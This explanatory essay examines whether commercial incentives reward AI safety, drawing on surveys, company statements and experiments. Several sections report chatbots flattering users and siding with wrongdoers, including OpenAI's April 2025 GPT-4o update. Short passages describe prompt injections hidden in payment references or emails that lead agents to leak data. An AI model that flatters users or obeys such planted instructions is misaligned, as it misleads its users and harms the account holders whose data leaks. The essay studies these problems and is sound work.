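# The commercial case for AI safety and security: trust, adoption and common standards

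## What the claim says and what its terms mean

The commercial case for AI safety and security is the argument that companies building and selling AI should make it safe because doing so is profitable. Customers avoid products they distrust, and failures are expensive, so a careful company ought to earn more than a careless one.

A bank, for example, might want an AI agent to look after customer accounts. An agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself as well as answering questions, and this one would move money between accounts, block lost cards and change addresses. The bank, as the deploying company, buys access to the underlying AI model from a model provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and builds its own service on top.

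The bank worries that the agent might do damage, for example by misreading a message and paying the wrong person, or by talking a customer who is already in debt into another loan. *Safety* is how far an AI product avoids causing harm, whether to its user or to anyone else. *External harm* is harm to people who are neither the seller nor the buyer of the product. For example, a fraudster might get the bank's agent to draft a convincing letter to a pensioner who banks elsewhere.

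*Security* is how well an AI product and its data resist theft, tampering and takeover by attackers. An attacker might steal the records of customers' conversations, or write an instruction into the reference line of a payment so that the agent treats it as a command and reveals a balance. Poor security often leads to harm, so safety and security overlap, but an agent that no outsider can break into may still give ruinous advice.

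No bank can check all of this before it signs. Its staff can try the agent on invented customers for a few weeks and read whatever test results the provider publishes, but they cannot test every conversation that real customers will start. The provider knows more about the model's failures than the bank can find out, and this difference is the *information gap*. *Trust* is a person's or organisation's willingness to rely on a product without being able to check it fully, and *trustworthiness* is whether the product deserves that reliance. A bank that misjudges trustworthiness may sign for an agent that later empties accounts, or reject one that would have served it well for years.

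*Adoption* means buying a product or using it regularly. A three-month trial at two branches does not count, nor does telling a pollster that the idea sounds good.

### The five premises

For purchases like this one to make AI safer, several things have to hold.

1. People and organisations buy less of a product they distrust.
2. Their trust follows the product's actual safety.
3. Companies bear the cost of their failures.
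4. Competition leaves companies room to spend on safety.
5. Where one of these fails, a standard common to all competitors makes up for it.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the provider's income. If the provider loses a contract because the bank distrusts its agent, and the bank distrusts the agent because it is unsafe, then the provider can win business by building a safer agent. If the bank's trust didn't depend on actual safety, the provider would still want that trust, but might be able to get it more cheaply through marketing.

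Premise 3 concerns a provider's expenses. A provider that pays for the damage its agent does, through lawsuits, refunds or lost customers, has a reason to prevent that damage even if no buyer asks about it. Premise 4 concerns whether a provider can act on its reasons to prevent damage. It may know that three more months of testing would pay for themselves in the long run and still skip them, because a rival will have signed the bank by then. When each company cuts back on safety because its rivals do or might, the result is a *race to the bottom*.

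Premise 5 proposes standards as a remedy for the problems described in the other four. A *standard* is a written requirement against which someone can check a product or company, whether the law sets it or companies adopt it voluntarily. A promise to take safety seriously is not a standard, because nobody could show that a company had broken it. *Certification* is an outside body's statement that a product or company meets a standard, and it could spare the bank much of the testing that it cannot do well itself. A standard that binds every provider could also remove the advantage of skipping the tests. The premise expects a lot of standards, because buyers' ignorance, uncompensated damage and competitive haste are quite different problems.

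### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that safety is good for business may mean two things. The weak claim is that a product needs some safety to sell. An AI agent that sends one in twenty transfers to the wrong person will fail a bank's trial, and its provider knows this. Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim, which requires little more than that buyers notice gross failures and refuse to buy products that have them.

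The strong claim is that the market rewards *enough* safety. A reasonable measure of "enough" is the amount people would choose if they weighed the cost of preventing harm against all the harm prevented, including strangers' losses. On the strong claim, buyers' choices and the cost of failures keep pushing the provider until it has also dealt with faults that are rare, hard to see or harmful mainly to outsiders. For example, a trial will not reveal an error that appears once in ten million conversations. The strong claim requires premises 1 to 4 to be almost completely true, or a standard that makes up for any shortfall.

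People often cite evidence for the weak claim as if it supported the strong one. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reported that customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model, Claude, was more secure than its competitors. Those buyers cared about security and acted on it, but their choice of supplier doesn't show whether they wanted as much security as everyone affected would want. Kahn also found that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did better at the tasks they needed, especially coding.

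### Who has made the case

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* is an early official version of the claim. In 2023, several AI companies agreed to its eight voluntary commitments, which are grouped under safety, security and trust. Most of the text concerns duty, but it also gives commercial reasons. The companies accepted that thorough red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, is "essential for building successful products" and for public confidence. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) as core intellectual property for their business. "Trust" in this document mostly means things a company should do to earn trust, such as marking AI-made images, so it is closer to trustworthiness. The companies also agreed to develop shared standards and intended the commitments to last until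 regulation covered the same ground, which is an early outline of premise 5.

The best-known form of the argument is the *race to the top*, in which one company's safety practices push rivals to match them. It comes from Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with colleagues early the next year. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot, and Amodei decided not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. In *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME magazine, Perrigo wrote that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei compared the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both are worse off when both betray than when both cooperate. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield had analysed AI safety as a problem of this general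 kind in 2019. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry "so there is no prisoner's dilemma".

His main tool was the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's pledge not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. He hoped the pledge would push competitors to make similar ones and eventually inspire binding regulation. In early 2025, he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. They did publish similar policies, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators, which all the labs shared, could explain the resemblance equally well.

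The second half of the idea, after imitation by rivals, is that caution sells. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei made an early version of the point, that business customers care about models being predictable and factual. Jack Clark, another co-founder, put it to Perrigo as a wager: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". By December 2025, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was comparing the company's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests, in the WIRED interview *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Clark's wager and the WIRED headline both go well beyond the weak claim.

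Dario Amodei has since put more weight on common rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still describes the race to the top as an effort "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". In the same essay, he warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and he asks AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Kelly (2026), in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, reported that Amodei suggested at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, that the industry ask itself "what can we do to set standards for everyone?" Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation. In the terms used above, he once hoped that premises 1 to 4 would be mostly sufficient, and he now asks for premise 5.

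Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, defends the strong claim without that support. In an on-stage interview, he told the same Dreamforce audience, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, gives his reasoning at more length. Huang regards safety as an engineering problem, and says a company that doubts its product should hold it back until it is confident the market will value it. He believes market forces already push companies to do this, so they do not have to choose between speed and safety. Huang has an interest in speed because Nvidia sells the hardware the whole industry runs on, but that does not make his argument wrong.

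Others make narrower versions of the case. People who work in "trust and safety", the field of keeping abuse off online services, tend to focus on the finished product rather than the model. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* takes this approach. It recommends designing safety in from the start, along with clear governance and enforcement, as a way to widen adoption of chatbots.

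Advocates of for-profit safety work want to sell testing, monitoring and protection for other companies' AI. Their model is cybersecurity, where firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks built large businesses on preventing break-ins as these became expensive. The advocates expect lawsuits, fines and nervous investors to create a similar market for AI safety. They also value revenue as feedback, because a company selling a testing tool learns that nobody wants it sooner than a charity with a yearly grant would. The argument depends heavily on companies bearing the cost of their failures, and some advocates say the law must help to create that cost. Critics answer that customers pay for what helps them, which may have little to do with the dangers that worry safety researchers.

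### Who doubts it, and where

Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, gives reasons to doubt the first two premises. She cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, while use keeps climbing, which counts against the idea that distrust holds back buying. Her main point is about where trust comes from, and she draws it from airline advertising. By the 1930s airlines were keeping mountains, night flying and maintenance work out of their advertisements because each might remind people of crashes. Pan Am abandoned this caution in the 1980s by advertising its security, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. Gioino believes Anthropic is repeating the mistake with a television advertisement that showed a burning house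 and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted. If she is right, a company can lose public trust by talking about safety, however safe its product is. She offers the parallel as a marketing lesson and does not measure how the advertisement affected trust. She also grants that the same message reassured engineers, investors and business buyers.

Amodei's own account of his company gives a reason to doubt premise 3. He told Perrigo that Anthropic's unusual legal structure lets it "do the right thing" when something affects people outside the market transaction who never consented to it. A company that bore the full cost of its failures would not need a special structure for that. Others think the law already makes companies bear that cost. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, counts President Trump among those who point to civil or criminal liability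 for companies that fail to make their products safe.

Premise 4, that competition leaves room for safety, draws the most criticism, much of it from inside the industry. In a podcast interview reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amodei described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which the company's safety work makes harder to bear. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Mills describes the financial side of the pressure, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, which the leading labs will have to turn into profit. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, had told Perrigo that voluntary pledges "could easily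 fall by the wayside to the profit motive". In February 2026, Anthropic removed its own commitment to pause, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts.

Opponents of premise 5 object for different reasons. Huang thinks a common standard is unnecessary. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was stirring up fear to win rules it was best placed to meet. Amodei has long denied that his proposals favour large companies. The Canadian model provider Cohere objected to the leading labs setting joint standards, according to Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*.

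Other critics want common rules but do not want the labs to write them. *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* (Martin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed self-regulation at Dreamforce even as he called public fears justified. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but objects to leaving the remedy to the company currently winning it. It argues that regulation decides which uses of a technology the market rewards. The labs' plans also raise a competition-law problem, because rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

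## Harm to the buyer and harm to everyone else

A bank that buys an AI agent will pay to prevent harm to itself but has little reason to pay to prevent harm to outsiders. If the agent sends a customer's rent to the wrong account, the bank has to recover the money and apologise. If the agent helps a fraudster cheat a pensioner who banks elsewhere, she loses her savings at no cost to the bank. A safer agent would have prevented both, but only the misdirected rent gives the bank a reason to look for a better provider.

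Economists call a harm like hers an externality. The pensioner may distrust AI more than anyone at the bank does, but she isn't buying the agent, so her distrust doesn't reduce sales or protect her. She also can't pay the provider for a safer agent, because she doesn't know that this one exists.

The bank's own customers are in a better position. They did not buy the agent, but they can move their accounts if the bank serves them badly, so the bank has a reason to demand safety on their behalf. It makes sense to treat them as buyers one step further down the chain, and to keep the term "external harm" for harm to people outside the chain.

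### Five failures and who would pay to prevent them

| Failure | Who suffers | Who would pay to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A support chatbot invents a refund policy | The customer who relied on it, and the company if it honours the promise | The company running the chatbot |
| An attacker tricks an agent into leaking its owner's files | The owner, and other people whose details are in the files | The owner, often a great deal |
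| A model flatters its user | The user, and people the user has wronged | Perhaps nobody, since some users prefer the flattery |
| A model helps an attacker break into a stranger's network | The stranger | The stranger, who is not a customer |
| A model contributes to a catastrophe affecting millions | Almost everyone, buyers included | Everyone a little, and no single buyer much |

Suppose a shoe shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has ninety days to return a pair of boots, when the shop allows thirty. The shop either honours the promise or argues with an angry customer, and both cost it money within weeks. The shop chose the chatbot and can count the complaints, so a provider whose model invents fewer policies has a selling point. But the shop may accept a few wrongly promised refunds a month if the chatbot costs far less than human staff. If a customer gives up without complaining,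 she bears the loss instead of the shop.

The commercial case is strongest for securing the customer's own data. An attacker might hide an instruction in an email so that a law firm's agent, reading the inbox, sends the firm's files to a stranger. The firm that pays for the agent also loses the files, and the loss could cost far more than the agent ever saves. The firm already takes this danger seriously, because it was paying for locks, passwords and security staff long before it bought any AI. The protection also goes only to those who pay for it. The Salesforce customers who favoured Claude because they thought it more secure fit this pattern.

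Some of the harm from a leak still falls on people other than the buyer. The law firm's files hold details about witnesses and its clients' opponents, who never chose the firm or the agent. The firm will pay to avoid its own losses, but will consider theirs only to the extent that they lead to claims against it or bad publicity. Model providers are in a similar position with their weights. A provider guards them as valuable property, but their value to the provider doesn't include the losses hospitals would suffer if a thief used a stolen model to attack them.

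Demand may even work against safety when a model helps someone break into a stranger's network. The attacker may be a customer, and would see a model that refuses to help as a worse product. The stranger would pay to prevent the attack but isn't buying the model. Most buyers are not attackers and may not mind the refusals, but they have no obvious reason to pay extra for them.

Buyers have little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe, even though they would be among its victims. Suppose a disaster would cost each of ten million people $20,000, and a safeguard would lower its probability by one in ten thousand. The safeguard is worth $20 million to all of them together (ten million × $20,000 ÷ 10,000), but only $2 to each. If 100,000 of them are the provider's customers, those customers' combined share is $200,000, or 1% of the benefit. The provider probably couldn't collect even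 that, because customers are protected whether or not they pay, and each may leave it to others to pay. The same problem arises with any harm that spreads far beyond a provider's customers.

### Flattery, which buyers may reward

Flattery is an awkward case for the commercial argument because the person it harms may like it. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

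They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the one closest to ordinary use, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. They were randomly assigned either a flattering version or a critical one. Those who talked to the flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Part of the harm here is external too, because the other person in the conflict, who never used the chatbot, is less likely to get an apology.

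The experiment may exaggerate the demand for flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same work that they told the flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other chatbot to treat them as the opposite. The experiment therefore measured how much people prefer support to condemnation, but a company could sell a chatbot that falls between the two.

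*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) included that middle option. In the study, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A company could run a profitable business serving the 45% who preferred one of the other two, but the flattering chatbot had the larger market.

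These users may never notice the damage, which can be small, or trace it to a chatbot they enjoy. In another of their studies, 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal matters with one of the three chatbots or using none. Those with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social lives than those with the neutral one, rating them 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They also felt better understood by their chatbot and found the conversations more helpful.

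The best evidence against a runaway demand for flattery is an economics experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing, giving money away and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, at random, got no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. People found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference small enough to be chance. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model favoured the user's side, but there has been no significant trend towards more flattery since 2024.

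Ordinary flattery also did less damage in this experiment than most researchers expected. Of 249 experts, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people with opposite leanings further apart. The ordinary chatbot brought them closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because its advice still contained useful information. The more sycophantic chatbot brought them hardly any closer.

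These findings fit together if people like flattery up to a point. Companies then have a reason to supply that much and no more, and Conlon and Schwardmann think they may already be doing so. How much flattery people like probably also depends on the subject, since someone dividing savings between two funds wants a correct answer more than someone describing a quarrel with her sister does. The commercial case is weaker because the amount users like best may not be the amount that is good for them, and other people it affects, such as the sister, have no say in it.

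In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated a chatbot as more obsequious tended to trust it less and to be less keen on using it. But their ratings of its uncritical agreement were almost unrelated to trust or intended use. A company guided only by its users' reactions might therefore drop the fawning tone and keep the uncritical agreement.

OpenAI relied on users' reactions when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. It describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A small number of users tried the updated model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it sided with the users. It finished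 releasing the update on April 25. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it began restoring the earlier version the next day.

Users' ratings, the nearest thing to a market signal in this case, favoured the harmful version, and the warning came from staff whom OpenAI overruled. In the optimist's favour, the company reversed itself within days, without waiting for a court or a regulator. It then promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when user tests look good, which amounts to admitting that customers' approval is not enough.

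According to The Decoder, which drew on New York Times reporting, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a warmer tone in October 2025 because users missed the friendliness of the earlier GPT-4o. It added stricter safeguards in the same month. The company was then aiming to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### A safeguard that mainly protects strangers

Some safeguards do very little for the people who use the model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Moonshot cannot recall those copies or monitor their use, so it tried to make the model less useful to attackers before release. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), it removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in later training,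 while keeping general coding skills.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%, so the safeguard doubled the failure rate. The released model still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. TechInformed reported that British and American government institutes had already found K3 able to attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directed it and gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not block such work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

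The cuts in K3.1 Pro mainly protect the owners of systems like those, most of whom will never buy anything from Moonshot. Moonshot's customers gain little, and some are worse off, because a business that wants to search its own software for security holes now has a weaker tool. Moonshot itself recommends open models for that purpose. Companies had also adopted Kimi models well before the cuts. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the coding company Cursor and the delivery company DoorDash had used earlier versions.

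Moonshot made the cuts anyway, so a company will sometimes give up performance to protect outsiders. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws, which may also have influenced the decision. How much the cuts protect outsiders depends partly on Moonshot's rivals, because attackers can download a competing open model instead. Moonshot reported that one such model, from DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test.

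### Market failure, and how harm might come back to the company

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a market failure, in which companies may have less incentive to reduce risks than would be best for society. Its example is an AI system that lets people make intimate images of others without consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The market can fail to correct such harms even when they fall on the buyer. For example, the loss of social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured was gradual and hard to trace, and it affected the chatbot's own users.

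Defenders of the commercial case can reply that harm to outsiders ends up costing the provider money too. The stranger whose network goes down can sue, a regulator can fine the provider, and an insurer can raise its premiums. Newspapers will name the model, and a bank that would never have paid to protect another bank's customers may still drop the provider to avoid embarrassment. A far-sighted company would then treat strangers' losses as its own future losses and try to prevent them, as it does with data leaks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, includes a similar anonymous prediction that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. But another comment in the study predicts that market forces will push firms to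 release models even when they privately know that serious harm is likely.

The reply works only if someone discovers the harm, traces it to a particular model, and persuades a court, a regulator or the public that the provider is to blame. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible, because the model's developer, the company that builds an application on it, the company that runs the application and the user may all share responsibility. Tracing may be harder still for an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which attackers can run on their own machines. After a catastrophe, the provider could owe more than it owns. Public anger might also fall on the whole industry, in which case careful rivals would share the careless company's losses.

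## Whether people who distrust AI use it less

Even when an AI failure would hurt the buyer, a provider loses sales only if distrust makes people buy less. More than a billion people now use AI, though surveys repeatedly find that about half the public, and sometimes more, distrusts it. Distrust may do little to stop people from using AI, or it may reduce something that user counts don't measure, such as how often people act on an answer without checking it.

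### What people say about trust and use

The largest recent survey found that more people use AI regularly than are willing to trust it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the research.

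Participants rated how willing they were to trust AI, on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". Trusting meant relying on AI's output or sharing information with it. 46% were at least somewhat willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Yet 66% used AI regularly, so at least 20% of participants must have used it regularly without being willing to trust it. In the questions about work, though, "regularly" could mean as little as once every few months.

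People also rated AI's abilities higher than its safety. About 65% agreed that AI gives accurate and helpful output, but only 52% agreed that it is safe, secure and ethically sound. In Finland, one of the most sceptical countries, about half agreed with the first statement and about a third with the second. Gillespie and colleagues think this difference helps explain why people use AI despite their doubts. For example, a student may want a chatbot's help with an essay even if she suspects that it mishandles her data.

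American surveys show a similar mixture of use and distrust. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about 49% had used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. That figure may be older than the one for chatbot use, because Pew had already published it in 2025 and some of the attitudes in the article come from earlier surveys.

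Other polls that seem to measure distrust of AI measure other concerns about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 US adults in September 2026 thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Someone may say "too fast" because AI works well enough to threaten their job. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that about half of US adults expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships. Across 25 countries, Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

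Worries like these give people little reason to stop using AI themselves. A teacher who fears that chatbots will make the next generation less creative would hardly prevent that by giving up her own, and she would lose its help with marking. She is in a similar position to the buyers who would each pay only $2 to prevent a catastrophe. She could sincerely hold her view and vote for stricter rules, yet keep renewing her subscription.

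The best support for premise 1 in these surveys comes from people who don't use chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of US adults who never use them called worry about their personal information a major reason, and another 24% called it a minor one. Non-users are about half of all US adults, so more than a quarter of US adults say they avoid chatbots at least partly because of privacy. Distrust of chatbots' accuracy was another common reason.

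A safer product might not win all of these people over, because 60% of non-users also gave lack of interest as a major reason. The other 40%, about a fifth of all US adults, are probably easier to persuade and would still be a large market for a company that could convince them their data was safe. Some of the uninterested might also be persuaded, if they lost interest because they had heard that chatbots make things up.

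Distrust seems to matter less at work. Of the employees in the 47-country survey who never used AI in their jobs, 58% said it wasn't helpful or necessary for their work and only 12% said they didn't trust it. In several rich countries, including the United States and Australia, 15% to 20% cited distrust. Part of the gap between 12% and Pew's 54% probably comes from the questions. Pew asked specifically about personal information and let people call it a major or a minor reason, whereas the employees' survey listed distrust of AI tools as one general reason among several.

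All these figures concern AI as a whole, but customers choose between products. If people distrust every chatbot about equally, a careful provider may gain nothing over its rivals even though distrust shrinks the whole market. The Next Web reports that 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT, 24% had used Google's Gemini and 6% had used Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, has staked the most on a reputation for safety. Those shares also reflect fame, price and which chatbot came with people's phones, so they don't show that consumers ignore safety. But they also give no evidence that distrust of AI leads consumers to choose Claude.

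### Why those who trust AI also use it more

People who trust AI use it more. Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.23, so trust is associated with about 23% of the variation in use. Among employees, the correlation between trusting AI for work and using it there was 0.46. These correlations are strong for attitude surveys and could be read as evidence that raising trust would raise use.

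Surveys would show much the same correlation between trust and AI use if trust came from use. Suppose an accountant starts using an AI tool because her employer tells her to, and she comes to trust it after three months of correct summaries. A survey at that point would record a trusting user, although trust had nothing to do with her starting. People who give up after a bad experience also strengthen the correlation, since they end up with both low trust and low use. Distrust does reduce their use, but the survey results don't distinguish them from people who never had a reason to start.

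A third factor, such as training, may also raise both trust and use. If the accountant's employer trains her to use AI, she may use it more because she knows how, and trust it more because she knows where it goes wrong. In the 47-country survey, people with AI training reported more trust and more use, as did people who were younger, richer or university-educated. Usefulness is another likely cause. Expecting or experiencing benefits from AI correlated with use at about 0.4, almost as strongly as trust did, and with trust at 0.42 to 0.57.

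Comparing countries to show that trust drives adoption has the same weakness. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. But Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may bring larger benefits in emerging economies because it fills serious gaps in services such as health care. Someone who lives hours from a doctor has more reason to consult a chatbot, whatever she thinks of it at first, and more chance of finding it better than she expected.

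Over time, however, AI use has risen while trust has fallen. Gillespie and her colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By the end of 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI had fallen from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about it had risen from 49% to 62%. Over the same two years, the share of employees who used AI at work, even rarely, rose from 54% to 67%, with increases in all 17 countries. The researchers think that people who used AI more also saw more of its mistakes and adjusted their trust to match.

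This trend shows that use does not always follow trust, without showing that distrust is harmless. AI tools became far better and often free during those years, and nearly half of employees said they worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI. These factors could have brought in more customers than falling trust drove away.

What people say they would do also may not match what they do. In the same survey, four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as human oversight or independent checks, but nobody had to pay more or wait longer for the safer system. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% admitted relying on its output without evaluating it, and 56% admitted making mistakes in their work because of AI. About half had put sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools.

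Only 53% of all employees said they were willing to trust AI for work, so some people seem to act with more trust than they report. The comparison is rough, because the admissions come only from employees who use AI and include people who had done these things just once or twice. The employees were also risking their employers' secrets more than their own, which may have made it easier to paste in a customer list without much thought.

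### Experiments that change how much people trust

A good test of premise 1 would randomly vary how much people trust one AI product, then measure how much they use it. Random assignment would make the groups alike in age, training and need for AI, so any difference in use would come from the change in trust. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) comes closest to this. Their experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024, measured trust more thoroughly than use.

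Each participant read answers from Google's AI search to nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. One group saw them as plain AI answers. A second group saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result and was told that AI had not created it. The other four groups each saw AI answers with one addition: links to references, coloured highlighting that showed how certain each statement was, the percentage of users who found the information helpful, or an explanation of how AI search works.

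Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, from 1 to 7. The trust score was the average of these ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table shows the difference between each group's average and the average for the group given plain AI answers.

| What participants saw | Trust score | Willingness to share | Clicks per page |
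|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, labelled as not made by AI | +0.04 | +0.14 | −0.57 |
| AI answer with reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.33 |
| AI answer with certainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.41 |
| AI answer with other users' ratings | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.43 |
| AI answer with an explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.44 |

The AI label lowered trust by only 0.04 points on a seven-point scale, and even that difference may be due to chance. When Li and Aral reshuffled the group labels 500 times, a gap that large appeared 27% of the time. The label also made people slightly more reluctant to share an answer, and that effect passed the same check.

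Some of the additions had more effect. Reference links raised trust, and did so just as much when one of them was broken or irrelevant. Highlighting lowered trust, and lowered it by a further 0.34 points when it marked only the doubtful statements. If trust does bring in customers, a provider that marks its model's doubtful claims may lose some customers to one that adds links without checking them.

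Li and Aral also found that people with more trust in the AI answers clicked more, and they conclude that trust predicts behaviour. Their evidence is weak. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 0.1 more clicks, on pages where people typically clicked eight or nine times, and trust accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in clicks. The pages also contained the rating questions, so many of the clicks probably came from filling in the survey.

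The randomised groups don't support a link between distrust and lower use either. Those who believed the text was not from AI trusted it slightly more, if anything, but clicked less. Other users' ratings and the explanation left trust almost unchanged, but reduced clicks by about as much as the highlighting did. Reference links raised both trust and clicks, but they also gave people something to click on. Participants could not refuse the AI answer and go elsewhere, which is the choice that matters most to a provider.

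Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring demand in their flattery experiment, because they asked participants about using the chatbot again. But people may return to a flattering chatbot simply because they enjoy it, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of trust.

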